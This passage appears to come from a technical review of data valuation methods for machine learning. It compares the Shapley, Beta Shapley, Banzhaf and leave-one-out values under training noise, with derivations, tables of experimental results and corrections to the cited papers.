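Wang and Jia test the effect of training noise on CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small photographs in ten classes. They take 2,000 images, flip the labels of 10% of them at random, and measure utility as the held-out accuracy of a small convolutional network adapted from a PyTorch tutorial. They estimate the Shapley value by sampling random orders and the Banzhaf value with their own estimator, using 50,000 samples for each. They train five models with different seeds on every sampled coalition to get five sets of values to compare.

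They plot the results for 20 randomly selected images, five of them mislabelled. For the leave-one-out and Shapley values, the variation between seeds is much larger than the values, and the values of mislabelled images overlap heavily with those of clean ones.

| Value | Average rank correlation between runs |
|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.001 |
| Shapley | 0.038 |
| Banzhaf | 0.856 |

A rank correlation of 1 means two runs order the images identically, and 0 means the orders are unrelated. So changing the seed almost entirely changed the rankings under the leave-one-out and Shapley values, but changed the Banzhaf ranking little.

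Wang and Jia also measure the share of images in the top or bottom k% that stay there in all five runs. For leave-one-out and Shapley, this share is below 10% for every k up to 50. Random rankings would keep about 6% of the images in the top half there in all five runs, so the Shapley result is hardly better than chance.

This is strong evidence that training noise can make Shapley rankings useless at a budget this size. It is weaker evidence against efficiency, because leave-one-out violates the axiom and did even worse. The five runs also reuse the same coalitions, so their agreement shows that the Banzhaf estimates depend little on the seed, but not that they are close to the true values. Wang and Jia note that the results depend partly on the estimators.

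### Averaging over repeated training

The obvious way to handle training noise is to define U(S) as the expected score over all seeds. *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* warns that if a coalition's score depends on chance, the comparison between having an example and not having it is ill-defined. The expected score is a fixed number, so this definition also makes the comparison well-defined.

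Wang and Jia accept this as the natural definition but object that estimating it takes too much computation. Averaging k runs divides the standard deviation of the noise by √k, so reducing it to a tenth takes 100 runs on each coalition. In another experiment, on datasets of only 200 and 500 examples, they average up to 50 runs on each of 2,000 sampled coalitions to get reference values, which takes 100,000 trainings for each semivalue. The Banzhaf ranking is the most stable there too, but its lead shrinks as averaging reduces the noise.

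The Shapley value's uneven weights make it sensitive to a few runs, but they also make it clear which runs to repeat. In the 20-example case, the 20 runs on single examples and the 20 runs on all but one cause 94% of the variance in the Shapley gaps. Running each of these 40 coalitions 100 times would reduce the error in a gap from 0.11σ to about 0.03σ. This would take 3,960 extra runs, less than 0.4% of the roughly one million that the exact calculation already requires.

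With 2,000 images, nobody can evaluate every coalition, and there is usually no need to train on the same one more than once. Semivalues are linear, so the average of the values from noisy scores is the value under the expected score. With simple random sampling, training once on each of 1,000 new coalitions is at least as good as training five times on each of 200, because the new coalitions average out the noise and also reduce the sampling error. The leave-one-out value cannot benefit from new coalitions because it depends on only n+1 of them. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, leave-one-out had 50,000 runs, enough for about 25 on each of its 2,001 coalitions, and its rankings were still unrelated from one set of runs to the next.

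For language models, a single repeat can take a lot of compute. In the setting that Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues study, every coalition of data sources normally requires its own alignment run, so ten sources require 1,023 runs, or 5,115 with five seeds. They prove that, if training reaches an exact optimum, the models trained on single sources are enough to reconstruct how any coalition's model would score different responses relative to each other. Ten sources then require ten runs, or fifty with five seeds. However, an unlucky run on one source would affect every coalition that contains it.

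*MAGIC* (2025) removes the randomness instead of averaging over it, by fixing the model's starting weights and the data order. The model's output then changes only when the weights on the training data change. This suits questions about one model. Data values computed with a fixed seed would be reproducible, but another seed could rank the data differently. To predict the average behaviour of the training method, *MAGIC* also averages over seeds.

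### When the variation is part of the answer

An average over seeds can hide useful information. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) treats each training run as a draw from a distribution of possible models and measures how removing an example changes that distribution. One measure is the difference in means, which is the leave-one-out value under expected utility if the quantity compared is the utility score. Others are the change in variance and the Wasserstein distance, which is how far one distribution must shift to match the other.

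In a small regression problem, the most influential example depended on the measure. Removing one example shifted the mean prediction at a test point the most. Removing another shifted the mean only modestly but made the predictions vary much more between runs, and had the largest effect by Wasserstein distance. For some images of handwritten digits, removal was predicted to change the variance a lot and the mean very little, and retraining confirmed this.

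A data value based on expected accuracy could therefore be low for an example that makes training much more reliable. If U(S) were instead defined as the variance of the score between runs, a semivalue would measure how much each example contributes to that variance, but estimating it would take at least two runs for every coalition.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues avoid most of the retraining by differentiating through the steps of a training run to estimate how the final model would change if an example counted for less. But they remove examples only from the full training set. Their work describes training noise better than a single average does, though it does not determine how much weight small and large coalitions should get.

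*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) deals with learners whose behaviour affects the data they receive later. Removing one early example can change all the data that follow. Averaging over any number of seeds on a fixed dataset would miss this effect.

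## Beta Shapley: changing the weight on each coalition size

Kwon and Zou base the weights on how clearly an example's contribution at each coalition size stands out from the variation in the surrounding data. They conclude that small coalitions are the most informative and propose Beta Shapley, a family of semivalues that can give those coalitions more weight. In their tests, the versions that do so find wrong labels better than the Shapley value. The Shapley value does best when the task is to remove examples from the full training set.

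### Signal and noise at each size

Suppose we want to value one email, z, in a spam filter's training set of n emails. Kwon and Zou write Δⱼ for the average marginal contribution of z to all coalitions of j−1 other emails, so the size j includes z. They treat the other emails as independent draws from a population, so Δⱼ varies with which emails are drawn. The signal-to-noise ratio at size j is the absolute value of Δⱼ's mean divided by Δⱼ's standard deviation.

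The mean usually shrinks as j grows, because one more email teaches a model little when it already has many. For the variance, Kwon and Zou's Theorem 1 states that

Var(Δⱼ) / (j²ζ₁/n) → 1 as n grows

The term ζ₁ measures how much one other email affects z's contribution. It is the variance that remains after averaging that contribution over every member of the coalition except one.

The theorem requires the size j to grow more slowly than √n, if it grows at all (j = o(√n)). It also requires the ratio ζⱼ/(jζ₁) to stay bounded, where ζⱼ is the variance of z's contribution to a single random coalition, so the separate effects of individual members must always account for at least some fixed share of that variance. Kwon and Zou know of no general proof that the ratio is bounded, but it falls as j grows in their linear and logistic regression examples.

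In the variance j²ζ₁/n, ζ₁ also depends on j, since each member matters less in a larger coalition, so the variance need not grow with the square of the size. Estimating a mean is one example. Let the data points be draws from a standard normal distribution, let a coalition's utility be minus the squared error of its sample mean, and let z = 1. On average, adding z to s others improves the utility by 1/(s(s+1)). For all but the smallest coalitions, ζ₁ is about 4/s⁴, so the standard deviation of Δⱼ is about 2/(s√n). Both the signal and the noise shrink as coalitions grow, but the signal shrinks faster, so the signal-to-noise ratio, about √n/(2s), still falls.

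With 500 examples, the noise equals the signal when z joins about 12 others, and is about 45 times the signal when z joins all the rest. Moving weight towards small coalitions would help here. Excluding the empty set, coalitions of up to 22 others account for 96% of z's expected Shapley value, and ignoring all the larger ones would cut the value's standard deviation by more than half.

For learning problems in general, Theorem 1 does not cover most of the coalition sizes that Kwon and Zou blame for the noise. In a dataset of 500 points, √n is about 22, and the Shapley value puts 96% of its weight on larger sizes. The theorem describes a limit, so 22 is not a sharp boundary, but a coalition with any fixed share of the data, even 1%, eventually exceeds √n as the dataset grows. Tamine and colleagues mention later work that derives confidence intervals for Shapley data values from a theory in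 which the subsets grow with the dataset.

The evidence against large coalitions is therefore experimental. Kwon and Zou generated 500 examples from a regression model with ten features and 500 from a classification model with three, and estimated the ratio at each coalition size over 50 repetitions. The ratio generally fell as coalitions grew, both in these synthetic datasets and in four real ones.

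A low ratio means that one example's contribution is uncertain, but good and bad examples might still be easy to tell apart. The paper therefore also compared clean and mislabelled examples, using 200 examples per dataset with 10% of the labels flipped. In small coalitions, the two groups' average contributions were far apart. In all four datasets shown in the main text, the groups' 95% confidence bands overlapped once j passed 150. This is direct evidence against the largest quarter of the sizes, but weaker evidence for favouring the very smallest, as the best-performing weights do.

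### From a Beta distribution to the size weights

Kwon and Zou draw the joining probability t from a Beta distribution because this gives the weights a closed formula. With the Beta density in the mixture integral for semivalues, the weight on one particular coalition of s others is

p(s) = ∫ tˢ (1−t)ⁿ⁻¹⁻ˢ · t^(β−1) (1−t)^(α−1) dt / B(α, β)

The Beta function B(x, y) is the integral of t^(x−1) · (1−t)^(y−1) from 0 to 1, so collecting the powers of t and of 1−t gives

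p(s) = B(s+β, n−1−s+α) / B(α, β)

Multiplying by the number of coalitions of that size, C(n−1, s), gives the total weight q(s). For whole numbers, B(x, y) = (x−1)!(y−1)!/(x+y−1)!, so B(4,1) = ¼, and the weights of Beta(4,1) with four examples are:

| Others already in the coalition, s | C(3, s) | B(s+1, 7−s) | q(s) = 4 · C(3, s) · B(s+1, 7−s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/7 | 20/35 |
| 1 | 3 | 1/42 | 10/35 |
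| 2 | 3 | 1/105 | 4/35 |
| 3 | 1 | 1/140 | 1/35 |

When β = 1, the weight on size s+1 is the weight on size s multiplied by (n−1−s)/(n−2−s+α). Here the factors are 3/6, 2/5 and 1/4. If α is also 1, every factor is 1, which gives the Shapley weights. A larger α makes the weights fall faster as coalitions grow, while a larger β moves weight towards large coalitions.

With 200 examples, the number Kwon and Zou use in most of their experiments, the weights differ greatly:

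| Value | Joining the empty set | Joining at most 10 others | Joining 100 or more others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(16,1) | 7.4% | 58% | under 0.01% |
| Beta(4,1) | 2.0% | 20% | 6.4% |
| Shapley | 0.5% | 5.5% | 50% |
| Beta(1,4) | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 94% |

Theorem 1 does not specify how large α should be, and a fixed α does not keep the weight within the theorem's range as the training set grows. Under Beta(16,1), a coalition contains on average one in 17 of the other examples. That average is about 12 when n is 200, which is below √n, but about 588 when n is 10,000 and √n is 100. To keep the average below √n, α would have to grow with the training set, and adding a useless record could then change the other examples' values.

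### What the subsampling theorem proves

Kwon and Zou also prove a theorem about subsampling, which means training on a random part of the data to save computation or avoid poor examples. For this theorem, they replace the performance score with the fitted parameters, such as regression coefficients, so an example's value is a vector showing how far and in which direction the example moves the fit.

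Suppose we draw examples with probability proportional to the lengths of these vectors, and weight each one by the inverse of its probability to correct for the uneven sampling. By the theorem, the variance of the resulting estimate reaches the minimum possible for this kind of sampling as the dataset grows.

Different size weights lead to the same sampling probabilities because adding an example to a large coalition of size j moves the fit by about 1/j times a fixed vector, the example's influence function. Averaging over sizes therefore multiplies every example's vector by the same factor. Ting and Brochu had already shown in 2018 that sampling probabilities based on influence functions are optimal.

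The formal version requires β to be at least 1, so that the smallest coalitions, where the approximation fails, have a negligible effect as n grows. The informal version in the main text puts the condition on α instead. The Shapley value, Beta(1,1), also meets the formal condition, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer Beta(16,1). The theorem also doesn't cover Kwon and Zou's subsampling experiment, which uses values based on accuracy and replaces negative values with zero.

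### Results on fifteen datasets

Kwon and Zou compared the values on 15 two-class datasets, 14 real and one synthetic. For each dataset, they trained logistic regression on 200 examples and measured utility on another 200, with 10% of the labels flipped in both sets, and repeated everything 50 times. To find wrong labels, they split the values into a low and a high cluster and flagged every example at or below the low cluster's average. In the subsampling test, they drew 50 of the 200 examples, favouring those with high values, trained a model on them and measured its accuracy on 1,000 new examples.

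| Value | Finding wrong labels, average F1 | Training on 25% of the data, average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions to coalitions of one only | 0.442 | 0.750 |
| Beta(16,1) | 0.458 | 0.757 |
| Beta(4,1) | 0.451 | 0.757 |
| Shapley | 0.411 | 0.749 |
| Beta(1,4) | 0.259 | 0.612 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.178 | 0.564 |
| Random choice | not tested | 0.722 |

Beta(16,1) beat the Shapley value at finding wrong labels on 13 datasets, tied on one and lost on one. Two datasets, Fraud and Apsfail, account for almost half of the total gain. Leave-one-out did hardly better than flagging half the examples at random, which would score about 0.17. Every value in the table except Shapley violates efficiency, including both the best and the worst performers. The results therefore support giving more weight to small coalitions than to large ones, but they don't show that dropping the efficiency axiom helps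 by itself.

In the subsampling test, the Shapley value improves on random choice by 2.7 percentage points, and Beta(16,1) adds only another 0.8. Beta(1,4) and leave-one-out do much worse than random choice.

Kwon and Zou also looked for real labelling errors in CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Earlier researchers had estimated that 5.85% of its test labels were wrong. On the ten most easily confused pairs of classes, Beta(16,1) had an average F1 of 0.225, the highest of the data values tested. On the three pairs with the most errors, which all consisted of tree classes, it scored 0.307. A specialised method that looks for labels the model has low confidence in scored 0.273, although its developers had helped to identify the errors.

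### Too much weight on the smallest coalitions

The rule in the first row of the results table is an extreme case, and it did worse than Beta(16,1) in both tests. Kwon and Zou attribute this to training often failing with so few examples. The rule still found wrong labels better than the Shapley value did.

Beta(16,1) has a milder form of the same problem. A spam filter needs at least one spam and one legitimate email to learn to separate them. With 200 examples and equally common classes, about 20% of Beta(16,1)'s weight falls on contributions to coalitions that lack one of the classes, compared with 1.5% of the Shapley value's weight.

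Contributions to the empty set are the least useful for finding wrong labels. A classifier trained on one email can only predict that email's label for everything, so its accuracy depends on how common the label is, not on whether it fits the email. As α increases without limit for a fixed training set, all the weight moves to these contributions, so beyond some point a larger α must make detection worse. Kwon and Zou tested no α above 16. Beta(16,1) was the best method on six datasets and Beta(4,1) on five, so the best α varied even for one task and one kind of model.

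### Later comparisons with the Shapley value

Wang and Jia repeated the search for wrong labels with small neural networks, whose scores vary between training runs. They also flipped 10% of the labels, but flagged the 10% of examples with the lowest values instead of using clusters. For nine of the datasets that Kwon and Zou had used, again with 200 examples each, they report results for both Beta Shapley and the Shapley value. The average F1 scores on these nine are:

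| Value | Logistic regression, flagging by cluster | Neural network, flagging the lowest 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 0.438 | 0.443 |
| Beta(4,1) | 0.490 | 0.424 |
| Beta(16,1) | 0.502 | 0.376 |

With neural networks, the order reversed, and the Shapley value beat Beta(16,1) on seven of the nine datasets. One of those seven results, for 2DPlanes, is doubtful because Beta(1,4) and Beta(1,16) have exactly the same scores and standard errors as Beta(4,1) and Beta(16,1), which looks like a copying mistake. Without that dataset, the Shapley value is ahead on six of eight.

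Training noise could explain the reversal, since favouring small coalitions makes the values depend more on a few runs. But the flagging rule changed too, and the estimation method may also have mattered. Kwon and Zou's estimator picks every coalition size equally often and then multiplies each contribution by its weight. With 200 examples, half of its samples use coalitions of 100 or more other examples, which Beta(16,1) gives almost no weight.

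Wang and Jia have no Beta Shapley results for their larger datasets because they found this estimator numerically unstable. They put the limit at 1,000 examples in one place and at 500 in another, without explaining the cause. A likely cause is the binomial coefficient in the weight formula, which becomes too large for standard floating-point numbers once n passes about 1,030. Computing each weight from the previous one, as in the shortcut above, avoids the problem. The instability is therefore probably a fault in the implementation and not a reason to reject the weights.

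Later work ran Beta Shapley on 1,000 examples. *OpenDataVal* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2023), which Kwon and Zou co-authored, compared eleven data valuation methods on nine datasets, mainly with logistic regression. It used Beta(4,1) as the default because that often did better than Beta(16,1) in its settings. Beta Shapley had done better than the Shapley value in the original paper, but in *OpenDataVal* the two received the same grade in all four tasks: finding wrong labels, finding corrupted features, removing the most valuable examples and adding the least valuable first.

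Jiang and colleagues' estimation method may have hidden a difference. They added examples in random order and stopped once ten additions had left the score unchanged. Since they measured utility as accuracy on only 100 examples, many additions would change nothing, and the procedure may rarely have reached large coalitions. The estimated Shapley values would then depend mostly on small coalitions, much as Beta Shapley values do.

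For finding wrong labels, the choice between Beta Shapley and the Shapley value mattered less than using a different kind of method. Data-OOB, which trains many models on random samples of the data and measures how well each label agrees with the predictions of models that were not trained on it, was clearly the best in most cases. On the physics dataset MiniBooNE with 20% wrong labels, it had an F1 score of 0.65, and the next best method had 0.53. But it was often worse than random at finding the most helpful examples, which Beta Shapley and the Shapley value both did well.

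*Losing is for Cherishing* (2025) used the *OpenDataVal* software to test a faster valuation method, which makes a trained model forget data instead of retraining it. The new method and Beta Shapley did best in the removal tests. Removing the examples they ranked lowest reduced accuracy less than it did with other methods, and removing the examples they ranked highest reduced it more. This supports using Beta Shapley to identify both the least and the most valuable examples.

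### Matching the weights to the task

Kwon and Zou's last two experiments suggest why the best weights differ between tasks. In the addition test, they started with ten random examples and added the others from highest value to lowest. Accuracy rose fastest with Beta(16,1). In the removal test, they started with all 200 examples and removed them from lowest value to highest. The Shapley value did slightly better than the other methods in this test and was the best method on the most datasets.

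Their explanation is that removal starts from the full dataset, so contributions to large coalitions matter, and equal weights capture these better. The scoring rule is consistent with this explanation because it covers only the first 100 removals, and at least 100 examples remain after each one. Beta(16,1) puts almost no weight on contributions to coalitions of 100 or more examples, while the Shapley value puts half its weight there.

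If matching the coalition size were all that mattered, Beta(1,4) should have performed best, since it puts 94% of its weight on the relevant large coalitions. It probably didn't because its values are too noisy. The Shapley value may do well because it uses both these coalitions and small ones, where good and bad examples are easier to tell apart. If so, the benefit comes from covering every size and has nothing to do with the efficiency axiom's constraint on the sum of the values.

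This also limits what the low signal-to-noise ratio can justify. Someone deciding which emails to delete from a large training set needs to know what each email contributes when most of the others are present, and a precise estimate of what it would add to a set of ten measures something else. Someone with room for only a few emails does need to know what each would add to a small set.

Tian and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2026 when they tried different semivalues with their own selection method. The method values each training example separately for every validation example, then picks a set that covers as many validation examples as possible. Beta(4,1) could have an advantage when they selected very few examples, because contributions to large coalitions matter less in that case. But Beta(1,4) did not perform well for very large selections. They suggest that because it gives little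 weight to small coalitions, it may pick less helpful examples early on, and these then stay in the selected set.

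## Data Banzhaf: the safety margin argument for equal weight on every coalition

Wang and Jia choose the weights that let a ranking withstand the largest error in the utilities. Among all semivalues, the Banzhaf value does this best, and it gives every coalition the same weight. The proof is short, but it depends on which pairs of examples are compared and on how the size of an error is defined.

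Lionel Penrose introduced the Banzhaf value in a 1946 paper on majority voting. John Banzhaf reinvented it in a 1965 law review article, and James Coleman did so again in 1971. In a vote, a coalition's utility is 1 if it has enough votes to win and 0 otherwise. A voter's Banzhaf value is the share of the other voters' coalitions that change from losing to winning when the voter joins.

Suppose three shareholders hold 50, 49 and 1 votes, and a decision needs 51. The largest shareholder turns three of the four possible coalitions of the others from losing to winning, so its Banzhaf value is ¾. The shareholders with 49 votes and 1 vote have the same value, ¼, because each is decisive only when joining the largest shareholder alone. The values sum to 1.25 although the full group's utility is 1, which is acceptable when the goal is to measure influence and there is no payoff to divide.

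### Pairs that the true utilities clearly separate

If two examples are almost equally useful, a tiny error can reverse their ranking under any semivalue. Wang and Jia therefore consider only pairs in which one example is clearly better. Examples i and j are τ-distinguishable if the difference U(S ∪ {i}) − U(S ∪ {j}), averaged over all coalitions S of s other examples, is at least τ for every s from 0 to n−2.

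In the four-example game, a scores 6 points more than c when each is the only training example. With one other example, a ties with c if that example is b and leads by 2 points if it is d, for an average lead of 1. With both b and d, a leads by 2. The pair is therefore τ-distinguishable for any τ up to 1, and so is the pair of a and d. No other pair qualifies. For a and b, which one is better depends on the coalition size.

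The safety margin of a semivalue is the size of the smallest change in the utilities that can reverse or tie a τ-distinguishable pair. The minimum is over all pairs and all utility functions that separate them by τ. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in the 2ⁿ scores.

For the leave-one-out value, we can find the margin by hand. If i leads j by τ, the full set scores τ higher without j than without i. Lowering the first score by τ/2 and raising the second by τ/2 makes the two examples tie. This change has size √(τ²/4 + τ²/4) = τ/√2, or about 0.71τ. Wang and Jia's Theorem 4.4 gives τ instead, because of a slip in the proof of their general formula.

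### Why constant weights give the largest margin

The formula for the gap between two values, from the section on semivalues, is

ψ(i) − ψ(j) = Σ r(|S|) · [U(S ∪ {i}) − U(S ∪ {j})], with r(s) = p(s) + p(s+1)

where S runs over the 2ⁿ⁻² coalitions that contain neither example. The weights r(|S|) in this sum always add up to 1. If i is better than j by exactly τ on average at every size, the gap between their values is therefore τ under every semivalue, and the semivalues differ only in how easily an error can close it.

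The smallest change that closes the gap puts more of the error where the weights are larger. It lowers each U(S ∪ {i}) and raises each U(S ∪ {j}) in proportion to r(|S|). This gives

safety margin = τ / √(2 · Σ r(|S|)²)

The formula in Wang and Jia's Lemma C.1 lacks the factor of 2. Their proof correctly gives the weight r(|S|) to the score of S ∪ {i} and −r(|S|) to the score of S ∪ {j}, but when it sums the squares of the weights, it counts only one of the two. Every margin in the paper is therefore too large by a factor of √2. Since the factor is the same for all semivalues, the comparison between them still holds.

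The margin is largest when the sum of squares is smallest. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

1 = (Σ r(|S|))² ≤ 2ⁿ⁻² · Σ r(|S|)²

and the two sides are equal only if r(|S|) is the same for every coalition. The Banzhaf value meets this condition because all its weights are equal. Its margin is τ · 2^(n/2−1) on the published scale, which is Theorem 4.6.

The table gives margins in units of τ, also on the published scale. The Beta(4,1) figures come from substituting its weights into Lemma C.1.

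| Value | n = 4 | n = 10 | n = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Beta(4,1) | 1.44 | 2.89 | 5.38 |
| Shapley | 1.90 | 5.84 | 13.0 |
| Banzhaf | 2 | 16 | 512 |

The Shapley margin grows roughly in proportion to n, while the Banzhaf margin doubles with every two examples added. Wang and Jia suggest that the difference between the Shapley and leave-one-out margins explains why the Shapley value often selects data better than leave-one-out when training is random. They acknowledge that it also does better with deterministic learners and that they have no explanation for this.

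Other semivalues share the largest margin with the Banzhaf value, because the sum p(s) + p(s+1) is also constant when the weights alternate between one number for even sizes and another for odd sizes. Wang and Jia reject such rules because nothing justifies treating odd and even sizes differently. Every semivalue with the largest margin still ranks the examples as the Banzhaf value does, because the gap formula contains only the sums r(s).

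The formula also applies to random noise. If every score has an independent error with standard deviation σ, the error in the gap has standard deviation σ · √(2 · Σ r(|S|)²), which is στ divided by the margin. For 20 examples, this gives the same errors as the earlier calculation. The Banzhaf value therefore has the smallest error under independent, equally large noise as well as under the worst possible noise. Wang and Jia tested this case by adding Gaussian noise to the scores of a logistic regression on ten synthetic examples, few enough to compute every value exactly. According to Li and Yu, the Banzhaf ranking was the most robust.

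### A clear difference at every size

The definition of τ-distinguishability excludes every pair that two semivalues could rank differently. If i is better than j on average at every coalition size, every semivalue gives i the higher value, because no weight is negative. The theorem is therefore about preserving an order that every semivalue already gives. It gives no reason to prefer the Banzhaf order of a and b to the Shapley order in the four-example game.

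The ranking of real examples by contribution often changes as the dataset grows. Covert, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for the Value of Individual Data Points in Machine Learning*, measured how much an example reduces a model's loss when it joins random training sets of 100 to 1,000 others. On average, an example's contribution to a set of size k was close to c/k^α. This formula explained at least 93% of the variation in average contributions across three datasets and three kinds of model. The exponent α was most often between 1 and 1.5, but it differed between examples, so many of their contribution curves crossed. In logistic regression, examples far from the decision boundary tended to have larger exponents, so their contributions shrank faster.

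For instance, suppose one example contributes 10/k^1.5 to a coalition of size k and another contributes 1/k. The first contributes more until k = 100, after which the second does. In a training set of 1,000, the Banzhaf value ranks the second higher because nearly all its weight is on coalitions of around 500. The Shapley value would rank the first higher if the formulas held down to the smallest coalitions. This pair is not τ-distinguishable for any positive τ, so the safety margin doesn't apply to it.

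The crossings also matter for choosing data. Covert and colleagues chose 20 images from a pool of 1,000 to add to existing sets of CIFAR-10 images. The images with the largest predicted contribution at size 100 raised accuracy by 3.28 percentage points when added to sets of 100, compared with 2.01 for random images. Images chosen for size 100 raised accuracy by only 0.05 points when added to sets of 1,000, hardly more than random ones. Images chosen for size 1,000 raised accuracy by 0.17 points in sets of that size, but did no better than random ones in sets of 100.

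Even when one example is better at every size, its lead usually shrinks as coalitions grow. The largest coalitions then determine τ, and the differences in small coalitions can be much larger than the theorem assumes. This can reverse the order of the semivalues by safety margin. In the four-example game, a leads c by 6, then 1, then 2 as coalitions grow. With the missing factor of √2 corrected, the smallest change that makes the two tie has size 4.47 under Beta(4,1), 4.02 under Shapley, 3.54 under Banzhaf and 1.41 under leave-one-out. Beta(4,1) and Shapley are therefore safer than Banzhaf for this pair.

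With more examples, shrinking differences matter much less. Suppose there are 20 examples, and i's lead over j is D when the model trains on each alone, D/2 when each joins one other example, and so on down to D/19. Making them tie then takes a change of about 38D under Banzhaf, 1.7D under Shapley and 0.04D under leave-one-out. The shrinking reduces the Banzhaf value's advantage over Shapley from a factor of 39 to a factor of 22.

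### An error spread over every coalition

The safety margin measures the total error in all 2ⁿ scores, which also grows with the number of examples. If each score has an independent error with standard deviation σ, the total is about σ · 2^(n/2). Wang and Jia note in another theorem that the total noise typically grows at this rate. An exponentially large margin therefore doesn't mean each score can be exponentially less accurate.

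Dividing the corrected margins by 2^(n/2) gives the typical error per score that each value is guaranteed to withstand. For the Banzhaf value, this is about 0.35τ for any number of examples. With 20 examples, it is 0.009τ for the Shapley value and 0.0007τ for leave-one-out, and both figures fall towards zero as examples are added.

Random noise does much less harm than these guarantees allow for, because most of it cancels in the average. How much cancels depends on how many coalitions are averaged. With 20 examples, the Banzhaf gap between i and j has a small error because it averages 262,144 comparisons. The gap would average 2¹⁹⁹⁸ comparisons if there were 2,000 examples, but anyone estimating it could sample only a tiny fraction of them.

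Wang and Jia discuss this limit in their appendix. Practitioners have to estimate semivalues from sampled coalitions, and a margin for those estimates would depend on the estimation method as well as the weights. Wang and Jia argue that such margins would not be comparable, because different semivalues use different methods, so they define the margin for exact values. This removes the effect of the estimation method from the comparison, but it means that Theorem 4.6 does not apply directly to any of their experiments with real datasets.

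### Why Wang and Jia assume the worst noise

An error no larger than the safety margin can reverse a Banzhaf ranking of i above j only if it lowers the score of every coalition that contains i but not j and raises the score of every coalition that contains j but not i. These make up half of all coalitions. A random seed has no connection to i or j, so it is very unlikely to produce this pattern. A leave-one-out ranking can reverse when only two training runs err in opposite directions, which happens easily.

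Wang and Jia defend the worst-case definition in a remark and at greater length in an appendix. They argue, in part, that the person choosing a semivalue may not know the source of the error. Hardware faults, software bugs and deliberate attacks can also change scores, and privacy rules may prevent anyone from seeing the dataset in advance. They compare their approach to differential privacy, which protects each person's record against any attacker. The definition also does not depend on a particular utility function, because knowing that function would require a score for every coalition.

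They also argue that training noise is too hard to model. Their example is a regression with a single coefficient θ, trained by gradient descent from a random starting value with variance v. After T steps at learning rate η, the variance of θ is

v · (1 − ηg)^(2T)

where g is the sum of the squared inputs in the coalition. The validation error then has a generalised chi-squared distribution, whose density has no simple formula. If the noise is this complicated in such a small model, they argue, designing a semivalue around the noise of a neural network is out of reach. Measuring the noise directly would mean training repeatedly on exponentially many coalitions.

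Wang and Jia's regression example is less discouraging than they suggest, because the variance of each score has a simple formula. The gap between two data values is a weighted sum of scores, so if the runs are independent, the variance of the gap depends only on the variances of the scores. The example also shows that noise can depend strongly on coalition size. If each training example adds 0.1 to ηg, ten steps leave 12% of the starting variance in θ for a coalition of one, and less than a millionth for a coalition of five. Equal weights are the best choice when the noise is about equally large for every coalition, but Li and Yu later found that other weights can be more robust when it is not. Wang and Jia accept in their conclusion that assuming arbitrary or adversarial noise may be too strict when the source of the noise is known.

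### The Lipschitz result

The Banzhaf value also limits how much errors in the utilities can change the values themselves, not just their order. Wang and Jia's Theorem C.3 compares semivalues by their Lipschitz constant, the largest possible ratio of the error in the values to the error in the utilities, with both errors measured in the Euclidean norm. The Banzhaf value has the smallest constant of all semivalues, 1/2^(n/2−1). This result holds for every utility function, so it does not require any pair of examples to be distinguishable.

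The Shapley value's constant is √(2/n). This follows from efficiency, because an error in U(N) or U(∅) changes the sum of the values by the full size of the error. No value that satisfies efficiency can have a smaller constant. For 20 examples, the constant is 0.32, compared with 0.002 for the Banzhaf value. This sensitivity comes from the efficiency axiom itself, whereas in the safety margin argument it comes from the weight that accompanies the axiom.

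However, the change that produces the Shapley constant moves all the values equally, so it does not affect their ranking. Someone looking for the worst examples can therefore ignore it, but it matters to someone who pays each contributor in proportion to the values.

Wang and Jia prefer the safety margin to the Lipschitz constant. Without efficiency, semivalues have different scales, so a change of 0.01 could be large for one and small for another. A semivalue's Lipschitz constant can be small partly because its values are small, so Wang and Jia consider it fairer to compare rankings.

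### Weight near half the training set

Kwon and Zou's argument and the safety margin argument lead to weights concentrated on very different coalition sizes. In a training set of 200 points, the Banzhaf value puts about 95% of its weight on a point joining between 86 and 113 others, while Beta(16,1) puts 58% of its weight on a point joining at most ten. In the earlier example of estimating a mean, the variation in the surrounding data is about 14 times the signal at the sizes to which the Banzhaf value gives the most weight.

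The Banzhaf value favours mid-sized coalitions because there are more of them, not because each one is more informative. Averaging over more coalitions removes more training noise. Suppose the difference between two examples is inversely proportional to coalition size, as in the 20-example case above, and all scores have independent noise of equal size. The weights that withstand the most noise are then proportional to the difference, so each small coalition should count for more than each large one. But there are so many mid-sized coalitions that the weighted average coalition size is only half an example lower than with the Banzhaf value.

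This argument requires a score for every coalition. A set of 2,000 examples has about two million pairs alone, so someone limited to 50,000 training runs has to sample coalitions and choose how many to score at each size. Mid-sized coalitions then have much less of an advantage from being so numerous.

Data Banzhaf also gives the smallest coalitions little total weight, so its values barely change when software skips them. *OpenDataVal*, the benchmark software used in several of the comparisons above, ignores coalitions of fewer than five examples by default, as *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* points out. With 200 examples, this setting affects contributions that carry about 32% of the weight in Beta(16,1) and 2.5% in the Shapley value, but a negligible share in Data Banzhaf.

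Giving more weight to mid-sized coalitions can also make rankings less sensitive to the choice of score. In *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation*, Tamine and colleagues ranked 100 training examples from each of eight datasets, once using accuracy as the score and once using F1-score. They compared the two rankings with Kendall's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. Banzhaf had the highest correlation on seven of the datasets. On the Titanic dataset, the correlation was 0.94 for Banzhaf and −0.19 for Shapley, and on a credit dataset it was 0.87 for Banzhaf and −0.47 for Shapley.

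Their explanation for Titanic is that the two scores agree most about contributions to mid-sized coalitions. This pattern depends on the data. On the Pol dataset, the correlation was only 0.40 for Banzhaf, compared with 0.67 for Shapley and 0.77 for Beta(4,1). Because the two scores differ systematically rather than randomly, these results support weighting mid-sized coalitions for a reason outside the safety margin argument.

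### Results on thirteen datasets

A stable ranking is useful only if it also separates good data from bad. Wang and Jia tested this with neural networks on 13 datasets, nine with 200 training examples and four with more. The two tasks were weighting training examples by their values and finding wrong labels.

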